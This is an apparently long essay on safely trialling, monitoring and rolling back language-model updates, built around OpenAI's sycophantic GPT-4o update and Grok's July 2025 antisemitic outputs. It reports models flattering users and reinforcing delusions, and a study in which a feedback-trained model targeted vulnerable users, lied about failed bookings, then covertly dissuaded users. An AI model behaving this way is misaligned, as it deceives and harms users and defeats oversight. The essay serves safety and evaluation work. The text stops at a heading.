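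The update combined several changes, which drew on user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means agreeing with people or flattering them when they need correction or an independent view. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

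Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said that it "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and decided to launch.

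*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the update, which staff called HH, was one of a handful of candidates in the A/B test. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. If the employees are right, the company knew which harm to look for and could have checked the A/B test's answers for it before launching.

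| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decides the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

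About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Detecting the problem took longer than the three days between the update's launch and the decision to roll it back, because users in the A/B test had received the update earlier. The most vocal users complained as soon as everyone had it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

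The rollback didn't fully remove the fault either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which it kept for its gains in maths, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, including the March one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporting of this kind cannot establish how far the chatbot caused each crisis, and few of the crises can be tied to HH, which was live for only a few days. But the cases do suggest that comparing HH with the March version would have understated the harm, since both shared the fault.

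### Why good results were misleading

OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test then compared versions partly by the same kind of ratings. Better ratings showed that the training had worked, but they were much weaker evidence that the answers had improved, because users can give a thumbs-up to an answer for being right or for being agreeable.

Usage has a similar weakness, since flattery gives people a reason to return. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a team can't treat higher usage as a sign that people are better off.

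The A/B test also had no measure that would have counted against a sycophantic model. A longer test with a million users would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model.

### Whether people notice flattery, and whether they want it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a conflict, 75% of those who had received a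 critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants called sycophantic and non-sycophantic models objective at the same rate. The sycophantic models rarely told people outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. People can recognise cruder flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated strongly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. But these ratings had almost no correlation with trust, apparently because obsequiousness lowered trust while excitement raised it. A developer could add a direct question about flattery to its user surveys, though it would probably catch only the obvious cases.

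Other experiments found that people don't want unlimited flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, and let some of them consult a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. People rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also suggests that people trust AI most when it validates them moderately.

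Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, may explain how these findings fit together. They gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how often it kept to the truth when a user pushed back. Accuracy was 81.9% with instructions to be objective, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with instructions to be strongly sycophantic. Separate groups then used the four versions to discuss policy or improve emails. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their ratings of the strongly sycophantic version and the version with no special instructions did not differ significantly. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference, and the tasks gave participants few chances to catch a factual error. Even so, an A/B test based on satisfaction could have rejected the most accurate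 version and treated the least accurate as harmless.

Sycophancy doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot on average pulled people away from their first inclination and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. About 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected the opposite. Choosing investments is very different from asking a chatbot whether to stop seeing one's family, but the result is still a reason to measure what happens to people as well as how agreeable the answers are.

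### Training a model on approval

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown how training on user ratings could go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, 2% of these users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before the training.

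The researchers also tried having a second model remove harmful examples from the training data. In a booking task, the assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect. These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but doesn't measure how often it happens with real people.

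Later work on real ratings is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%. Much of this 8.6-point gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, but the gap was 23.4 points where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For the same kind of claim, the gap was slightly negative in a collection designed to represent diverse values. Bias towards flattery therefore depends on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. Of the three groups of raters, Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most like users in a live trial.

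Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A team that tests a candidate model without users' stored memories could miss this increase.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports a measurement that the GPT-4o test had lacked. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

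In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional dependence and for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers on the psychosis and mania test rose from 27% with the August model to 93% with the October model. OpenAI built the test from cases its models had handled badly, so the figures do not show how common bad answers are in ordinary use.

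Commercial pressure remained. In the same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by year-end. Safety features may also not improve approval measures. OpenAI later tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference for or against them in everyday chats.

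### Grading a random sample

In a better trial, the team fixes the list of harms it will measure before it sees any results. Sycophancy could easily have been on OpenAI's list, because Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Each harm needs a definition that a grader can apply. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method, a grader model first classifies the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, among other labels. It then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags an answer only for failing to challenge something that needed correction, so agreeing with a true statement doesn't count as a fault.

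The team should then grade a random sample of answers from each version, regardless of how users reacted. Suppose 6% of the candidate's answers are sycophantic, meaning they endorse something they should have challenged. Users give a thumbs-down to 1% of ordinary answers but only 0.2% of sycophantic ones, because they like those answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the team would receive 940 complaints about ordinary answers and 12 about sycophantic ones. Judging by complaints alone, the team would think sycophancy was a small problem, even though it affected 6,000 answers.

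Random sampling works for harms this common. The severe outputs in the running example occur in only 6 per 100,000 answers, so a sample of 10,000 would contain none more than half the time. For these, the team has to grade every answer the candidate gives and have people read the flagged ones.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's mistakes can hide a large increase in harm, as in the replay example, but the team can correct for them. If c is the share of harmful answers the grader catches, f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags and h the true share of harmful answers, then

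share flagged = c × h + f × (1 − h)

and solving for h gives

h = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the grader catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In samples of 10,000 answers each, it flags 725 from the current version and 950 from the candidate, which makes the candidate look 31% worse. After correcting for the grader's errors, the current version's rate is (7.25% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 3%, and the candidate's is (9.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 6%, which is twice as high.

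The correction depends on c and f, which the team has to estimate by having people label some answers. If the team checked 500 harmless answers and found 25 false alarms, the true value of f could plausibly be between 3% and 7%.

| | Current version, sycophantic answers in 10,000 | Candidate version, sycophantic answers in 10,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If f is 3% | 552 | 844 | 292 |
| If f is 5% | 300 | 600 | 300 |
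| If f is 7% | 34 | 342 | 308 |

The estimated rate for each version varies widely, but the difference between the two rates barely changes. A team should therefore trust the difference more than either rate and put little weight on their ratio, which here ranges from 1.5 to 10.

This assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes with both versions, which may be false after an update. If the candidate flatters people more subtly and the grader catches only half of the cases, it flags 770 answers, and the same correction gives a rate of 3.6%. The doubling has nearly disappeared. To avoid this, people can check the grader on the candidate's own answers. They might read 400 of the 770 flagged answers and find 156 that are truly sycophantic, then read 1,000 of the 9,230 unflagged ones and find 33. Scaling up gives

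770 × 156/400 + 9,230 × 33/1,000 ≈ 605

or about 6%, give or take 1.2 points. At three minutes an answer, this takes 70 hours of reading for each version.

Developers often report only a grader's rate of agreement with people, which isn't enough for this correction. For example, the grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples, or 92%. But if only 3% of answers are harmful, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with people 97% of the time. Human checkers also make mistakes. OpenAI's grader for factual errors in GPT-5 agreed with them on 75% of claims, and when staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify more of the errors than the human checkers did.

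No correction helps if the definition of harm is wrong. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that answers classified as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive: they engaged with the other person's view in ways known to improve conversations between people who disagree. A developer who trains against such a measure may get a model that is colder and no more honest. The team should also use different graders for training and for measuring the result, because using the same one repeats the mistake OpenAI made with thumbs-up ratings.

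### Harm concentrated in a few people

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a small group. The Decoder reports OpenAI's rough estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence. With 800 million weekly users, the first group is about 560,000 people.

Suppose that group accounts for 0.07% of conversations, and that the current version reinforces a delusion in 10% of theirs and the candidate in 40%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about seven of theirs, and the overall rate of harm would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, far too little to detect. Once the team lets these people into the trial, it should grade all their conversations separately. At 5% of traffic, there would be about 350 of these conversations a day. About 35 would involve harm under the current version and 140 under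 the candidate, so the difference would be obvious within a day.

That works only for groups the team thought of in advance. The model trained on simulated users learned which users to target, and a developer might not know what those users had in common. The team can look for such a pattern by counting harmful answers per user. If 1% of answers are harmful and the harm is spread evenly, only about 11 of 100,000 people with ten conversations each will receive three or more harmful answers. If the same 1% falls entirely on 2% of users, about 1,900 people will. The grader's false alarms would make this difference harder to see, so staff would need to read the conversations of the users with the most flags.

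### Harm that builds up over weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt increasingly well understood by the chatbot, but no better understood by other people. In a separate experiment, 500 participants tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

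The difference of 0.19 points is small, and no single conversation would reveal it, but a fairly small test could. With about 400 people in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that each person stays in the same group throughout. The running example has so far assigned conversations at random, so someone with ten conversations a day would meet the candidate about once every ten days, and any slow effect would be spread across both groups. The team needs to assign people instead, and keep some of them on the current version after the full release, as LinkedIn sometimes does. It should also follow people who stop using the product, since those harmed by it may be among them.

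After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is a better measure than a thumbs-up on one answer, but participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study liked the sycophantic chatbot throughout the three weeks. The harm was in how they felt about other people. Usage records don't show that, so a developer has to ask users about it directly.

A comparison with the current version also can't reveal a harm that both versions cause, as with HH and the March update. Borrowing from the study's use of a neutral chatbot, a developer could give a third group a version instructed to be less agreeable and see whether those people fare better than the other two groups.

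### Giving doubts the power to block

The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update had noticed something that no measurement covered. OpenAI's promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence is sensible, because people who try a model by hand can notice a harm nobody has listed. But testers will sometimes object to a harmless change of tone, and a rule that any complaint blocks a launch would make them reluctant to speak up.

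A workable rule is to pause the release when testers raise a specific objection, until the team has measured the problem. The team can easily turn the complaint that HH flattered people too much into a question for a grader and a sample for people to read. With the sampling plan above, checking both versions would take 140 hours, or one working day for 18 people. If the measurement is inconclusive and the testers still object, someone whose success doesn't depend on usage should decide whether to release. The stopping rule should set how much measured harm ends a trial.

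### Reading private conversations

To measure unreported harm, the developer has to read conversations that users did not flag. Someone who presses thumbs-down has drawn attention to a conversation, but a random sample includes people who never expected anyone to read theirs. The conversations that matter most here, about delusions, suicide or a failing marriage, are also among the most private.

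Not searching conversations for harm also has a downside. In early 2025, OpenAI searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it wasn't yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. The company now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive alerts if their children indicate plans to harm themselves.

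A team can reduce the intrusion by using a model for most of the grading, removing identifying details, and having people read only the roughly 1,400 answers per version that the correction requires. For small groups, it can store daily counts and delete the labels for individual users, since a list of people who seem psychotic would be dangerous if it leaked. Counting harmful answers per user requires some record of each person, but the team can use random identifiers and delete them when the trial ends.

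Asking users for permission to read their conversations is fairer, but it distorts the sample. Someone in distress may well choose a temporary chat, which OpenAI's replay left out. The measured rate of harm would then be too low, and correcting for the grader's mistakes would not fix this, because the grader never received those conversations. Volunteers who agree to surveys and to having their conversations read could fill part of the gap, though people in a crisis are probably the least likely to sign up.

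## Stopping the trial, rolling back and repairing the harm

A team that counts severe outputs every day has to decide which count ends the trial. In the running example, a sound candidate averages 2 severe outputs a day at 1% of traffic, but by chance it produces 5 or more on about one day in 19. A rule that ended the trial on any such day would have an 80% chance of stopping a sound candidate during a 30-day trial.

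### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test has the same weakness. With a 5% threshold, it finds a difference between two identical versions only 5% of the time if the analyst fixes the number of observations beforehand and looks once. Every further look adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing all the data so far, instead of each day's data alone, helps only partly. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that ten evenly spaced looks at accumulating data raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

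Software teams routinely make this mistake. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix repeatedly running tests meant to be run once, to catch faults early in a release. The researchers simulated 100 trials of two identical versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the trials, although each was set to a 5% error rate. A test designed for continuous checking raised none.

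A team could instead divide its 5% among the looks, as Li and colleagues do for the stages of a release. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because Tuesday's total includes Monday's data, so the looks are far from independent. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compared such a division with a method built for continuous checking. The divided version gave looser estimates at every sample size tested and allowed checks only at the scheduled times.

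### A test that stays valid however often the team looks

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It keeps a running score of how much more probable the results are if the candidate is faulty than if it is sound. In the running example, faulty means 6 severe outputs per 100,000 conversations and sound means 2. A severe output is three times as probable at the higher rate, so each one triples the evidence. Conversations count the other way, because a faulty candidate should give 4 more severe outputs in every 100,000. Each 100,000 conversations therefore multiply the evidence by e⁻⁴, or about 1/55. After k severe outputs in n hundred thousand conversations,

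evidence = 3^k × e^(−4n)

Six severe outputs in the first 100,000 conversations bring the evidence to 13, and two bring it to 0.16.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents tests of this kind as bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the candidate is faulty, and the evidence is the gambler's wealth. If the candidate is sound, severe outputs average 2 per 100,000 conversations, so the average of 3^k is exactly e⁴ and the factor e⁻⁴ cancels it. The game is then fair and the average wealth stays at 1, which is why a team may look at this number whenever it likes.

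The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, someone who played until reaching 20 and then left would take home more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, if the candidate is sound, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. An e-process is any score that starts at 1, cannot go negative and cannot grow on average while nothing is wrong. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the inequality to monitoring a deployed model. If the team raises an alarm when the score reaches c, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/c, no matter when or why the monitoring stops.

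If the candidate is faulty, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows on average by 6 × ln 3 − 4, or about 2.59, per 100,000 conversations. Dividing the natural logarithm of the threshold by 2.59 gives the approximate time to stop, in units of 100,000 conversations.

| Stop when the evidence reaches | Conversations if the candidate is faulty | Severe outputs counted by then | Ville's limit on stopping a sound candidate | Actual chance in this example |
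|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62,000 | 4 | 20% | 14% |
| 20 | 116,000 | 7 | 5% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 178,000 | 11 | 1% | 0.7% |

These figures are slightly low because the evidence triples in one jump and usually lands above the threshold. For a threshold of 20, the average is nearer 131,000 conversations and 8 severe outputs. The overshoot also makes false stops rarer than Ville's limit allows, so in this example a threshold of 14 would keep them to 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds of this kind for tests with a fixed maximum length.

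### How much evidence to demand

The usual threshold of 20 comes from science, where people most want to avoid false discoveries. The case for a lower threshold in a trial that can do permanent harm is that a team that stops a sound candidate can start again next week, but it cannot take back a severe output. If the candidate is faulty, stopping at 5 instead of 20 avoids about 54,000 exposures, which would include 3 severe outputs, 2 of which the current version would not have given.

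However, a sound candidate has a 14% chance of a false stop instead of 3.5%. A company that tries 50 sound updates a year would halt about seven of them, compared with fewer than two at 3.5%. Lindon and colleagues warn that false alarms erode developers' trust in a test, and a team that has seen six false alarms may override the next alarm. A false stop also does harm when it delays a safety fix.

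Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty. If one in ten has a fault like the one in the example, the lower threshold prevents about two more severe outputs for every additional false stop, which seems worth a few days' delay. If one in a hundred does, it causes about five additional false stops for each additional severe output it prevents.

A team could respond in stages by pausing the candidate when the evidence reaches 5, reading and replaying the cases, and ending the trial if the evidence reaches 20 or the update turns out to be the cause. A pause only delays the trial, because users return to the current version while staff investigate. If the trial resumes, the evidence must carry over. Resetting it to 1 after each pause would give a sound candidate another chance of being stopped by mistake, and would erase the evidence against a faulty one.

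At this scale the threshold matters less than the two days it takes to discover severe outputs, a delay that adds about 12 more at either threshold. Stopping at 20 therefore means about 20 severe outputs in total, which is the team's whole harm limit, and stopping at 5 means about 17. Discovering them in one day would prevent 6, twice as many as lowering the threshold from 20 to 5.

### What can make the evidence misleading

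The test above is a bet on a tripled rate. If the candidate's true rate is 3 per 100,000, which is 1.5 times the baseline, the evidence against it shrinks on average and the team will probably never stop the trial. One remedy is to run several bets at once, for example on rates 1.5, 3 and 10 times the baseline, and track their average. An average of fair bets is still fair, a property used repeatedly in the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). At worst, one of the three bets has to reach 60 alone, which takes about 158,000 conversations instead of 116,000 if the rate has tripled. Detecting a rate of 3 per 100,000 would still take more than a million conversations and over 40 severe outputs, so the limit on total harm would end that trial first.

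Missed cases do more damage. If graders recognise only half of the severe outputs, a candidate that produces 6 per 100,000 conversations appears to produce 3. If the team still compares this with a baseline of 2, the evidence against the candidate halves with every 100,000 conversations, although the candidate is three times as dangerous as the current version. The team therefore has to measure the baseline with the same graders over the same days.

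The team can avoid having to know the baseline rate by grading an equal number of the current version's conversations. If the versions are equally safe, the next severe output is equally likely to come from either. If the candidate's rate is three times as high, the next severe output comes from the candidate three times out of four. Each severe output from the candidate therefore multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each one from the current version halves it. A rush of risky questions on a Saturday affects both groups equally. However, the evidence takes about 286,000 exposures to reach 20, instead of 116,000. Grading a larger share of the current version's traffic reduces that number.

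Late reports can mislead in the same way. If a team counts each conversation on the day it happens but each severe output two days later, the candidate's first 200,000 conversations appear clean. In the running example, the team would stop about three days too late, after 18 more severe outputs. The team should count a conversation only once its outcome has had time to surface. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* excludes the most recent data from any comparison that depends on known outcomes, but immediately runs checks that don't need outcomes, such as a test for corrupted inputs.

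Tripling the evidence for each severe output also assumes that the outputs are independent. If one parent asked the same question three times and got the same wrong dose each time, the evidence would grow 27-fold, enough to end a trial that has just started. Zhao and colleagues found in Uber's data that repeat use by the same people raised a sequential test's false alarm rate above its 5% limit. They corrected for this by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn. For rare harms, it is simpler to count only each user's first severe output.

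A team may also watch several kinds of harm. With ten separate tests that each stop at 20, the chance of at least one false stop could be as high as 50%. Stopping each test at 200 instead keeps that chance below 5%, but in the running example it raises the exposures needed from 116,000 to about 204,000.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the bet is fair. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch a single answer or conversation as it unfolds. Some were e-processes that had to learn from data how probable each score was for good and bad outputs. One of these exceeded its false-alarm limit on a weaker model's mathematics at the strictest settings. A plain threshold on the score performed about as well as the e-processes overall and raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the text. The threshold therefore seems preferable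 for stopping an answer. But in a trial, evidence accumulates over days and thousands of people, and a fixed threshold fails, as the 30-day example shows.

### When one case should end the trial

The same arithmetic shows when a single case is enough. Each case multiplies the evidence for a fault by the ratio of the suspected rate to the baseline rate. If agents running the current version delete a customer's data once in 100 million tasks, and a plausible fault would raise that to once in a million, the first deletion multiplies the evidence by 100. The deletion could still be a coincidence, but the current version would have had only a 0.2% chance of causing one in 200,000 tasks.

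A wrong dose in the running example is different. The current version also gives a severe output once every 50,000 conversations, so one case is weak evidence that the update is worse. The team can learn a lot more by replaying that conversation 20 times with each version. If the candidate repeats the wrong dose 15 times and the current version never does, the team has found a fault in the update and can stop the trial without waiting for more people to be harmed.

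A single case should also stop the trial if the limit for that kind of harm is zero, regardless of the statistical results. For most developers, the limit is zero for deaths, lost databases and leaked private data. The team may resume the trial if it finds that the update was not to blame. Continuing during the investigation would be unwise, because a second case from the same cause would be indefensible.

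An operator can switch off a model without knowing the cause of a fault, so if the fault is obvious from a few outputs, the operator should disable the model first and investigate afterwards. xAI should have done this in July 2025. Its update to Grok went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, according to a company statement reported by Engadget, and the bot was soon posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting. xAI said that it observed the undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. But the update stayed live until about 3 pm, 16 hours after its release, so at least three hours passed between xAI noticing the fault and disabling the bot.

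### Where developers use these tests

Netflix added its sequential test to the release process for its apps. In one case, the test took 65 seconds to detect that a new version made titles slower to start. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a drop in successful starts, caused by a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier tests, which looked at the data only once, would have taken 30 minutes or more. The sequential test compares the whole distribution of delays rather than the average, because a release can make the worst delays worse without changing the average. An updated language model can likewise produce worse extreme outputs while its average stays the same, but no test could find a severe output in 11 seconds, because nobody would have recognised it yet.

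The data a deployed model meets will change, but most changes are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed a method that raises an alarm only when a cautious estimate of the model's current error rate exceeds a cautious estimate of its original rate by more than a set tolerance. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images that were blurred, shifted or crossed with zigzags. Only the shifted images, which look the least altered to a person, consistently set off the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses the same problem and also aims to raise justified alarms sooner. Both methods need someone to learn the right answers, though Podkopaev and Ramdas allow those answers to arrive late.

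Zhou and colleagues' method reduces the number of answers people must check to determine whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. A second model acts as judge and selects the answers for people to check. Most such methods select answers on which the judge's confidence is low. This one also gives more attention to answers where the judge, if wrong, would be very wrong. When the judge was 99.9% accurate, a standard method that neglected these answers needed more human checks than it had with a judge that was 93.3% accurate. This suggests that a team looking for severe harm should keep reading some of the answers its grader rates as certainly safe.

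Such a test is even more important for automated developers. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may keep every change that seems to raise its score, and many of those gains are luck. *PACE* (2026) found that 33% to 53% of the changes accepted this way were not real improvements. A sequential test accepted none of the false improvements and kept the one real improvement. In another run with a small model, the agent that kept every apparent gain made about 15 changes and ended less accurate than it began.

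### Whether to go back at all

Rolling back assumes that the previous version still works. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, from November 2026, tests that assumption on models that predict things such as flight delays and weather while the data keep changing. Its policy retrains a model only after detecting a change, having enough known outcomes and measuring a real loss of accuracy. The retrained model serves 20% of cases, then all of them, and the policy restores the old model if the new one does worse.

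The researchers had predicted that this cautious policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but it did when one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction. In that setting, simple policies of frequent retraining had the best results on all 13 data streams. Removing the staged trial, and the rollback with it, improved the cautious policy's result on 11 of the 13. The trial kept rejecting new models that would have been better than the ageing one. When retraining counted for more, the cautious policy beat the simpler ones, but its lead was clear on only four streams.

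This is good evidence against automatic caution when the old model is getting worse and mistakes do little harm. It is less relevant to an assistant that gives medical advice, because the study counts all errors alike, so a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong guess about a flight. A language model also does not become outdated in the two or six days that a trial might take. If the current version is failing, however, the study's finding applies, and it may be better to repair that version than to return to it.

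The study's rules for retraining after a rollback are more widely useful. If corrupted input data caused the failure, the policy bars retraining until the data have been clean for a while. If the new model simply performed badly, the ban is shorter and ends early if the old model's accuracy collapses. In one later experiment, the system recovered under these rules but not under a single fixed waiting period. A language model developer could write down similar conditions to prevent its team from relaunching a withdrawn candidate under a new name with the same fault.

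### Carrying out a rollback

A 1% trial is easy to reverse because the current version already serves everyone else. Reversing a rollout near its end requires enough spare computers for the current version to take back all the traffic. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update took about a day. If the candidate in the running example had reached all users and the team moved them back evenly over 24 hours, the candidate would handle another 5 million conversations during the rollback. It would produce about 300 severe outputs in those conversations, 200 more than the current version would. Keeping the old version loaded for a few weeks after full release costs money, but it cuts the rollback time from a day to minutes.

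How quickly a trial stops also depends on who may stop it. A reasonable rule is that any engineer or safety reviewer on duty can stop the trial alone, at any hour, while restarting it takes a second person and a written reason. The clearest signals of harm should stop the trial automatically. The candidate model should also stop if the system that reports harm fails, because a lack of reports is then no longer evidence of safety. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* takes this approach, returning to the old model when known outcomes stop arriving in time.

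Editing the system prompt is faster than changing the model, and sometimes it is the right repair. xAI removed pieces of the prompt one at a time and traced the July fault to three instructions, which together told Grok to be blunt without fear of giving offence, match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. These instructions had led Grok to echo hatred already in a thread, so deleting them fixed the cause. xAI also restructured the system to prevent a repeat and published the new prompt. OpenAI's late-night prompt change in April 2025 could only restrain the model's sycophancy until the rollback, because the sycophancy came from training. Any prompt edit is also an untested update, so a team should test it on replayed traffic first, if only for an hour, and continue with the rollback in the meantime.

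Rollbacks can also fail. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a paper on robots and similar machines, describes a trial that crashes partway through. A simple program would record the trial as failed but leave the provisional version running. The paper's program restores the old software before reporting the error, and a test crashes the trial on purpose to check that it does. Any team could run a similar test.

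After an assistant is rolled back, users' conversations still contain the candidate's answers, and the current version reads them as part of the history. If the candidate wrote the wrong dose on Monday, the current version may repeat it on Tuesday because the dose appears to be settled. It may also rely on notes the candidate saved in the assistant's memory. A complete rollback therefore marks or removes what the candidate wrote, or restarts the affected conversations with an explanation. An agent's unfinished tasks are harder to handle, because abandoning one may leave a system half changed, so someone has to check each of them.

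### Finding the people affected

Repair starts with finding out who received which outputs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that each record contain an anonymous user or session identifier, every tool call with its result, and the exact versions of the model, prompt, tools and rules. Without the versions, a team cannot separate the candidate's answers from the others. Deleting the link between identifiers and accounts when the trial ends protects privacy, but the team can then no longer warn affected users. It could instead store the link separately from the conversations, let only a few people open it, and delete it after the follow-up period.

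The team then searches for the fault, which is easier than the original monitoring because the team now knows what to look for. Suppose the severe outputs in the running example turn out to be wrong drug doses. Two days at 1% of traffic produced 200,000 conversations, of which about 200 concerned doses. People can read all 200 in ten hours, including those the graders passed.

The developer needs to quickly tell each person who received a wrong dose what was wrong, what the right answer is and what to do now, such as calling a doctor. A notice that "some responses may have been inaccurate" doesn't include this information. The developer can put the message in the conversation itself, but someone who has stopped using the assistant will not see it, so an email or a phone call may be necessary. For urgent harm, the developer should send a short warning at once and the details later. The developer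 cannot reach people who used the service without an account, or a child whose parent asked the question and passed on the answer, and every later step will miss them too.

When the agent harms a computer system, the team restores what it can from snapshots, then looks for harm that snapshots cannot undo. It replaces any passwords or keys the agent read, asks recipients to delete misdirected messages, and tells the owners of outside systems what the agent did there.

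### How much a correction can undo

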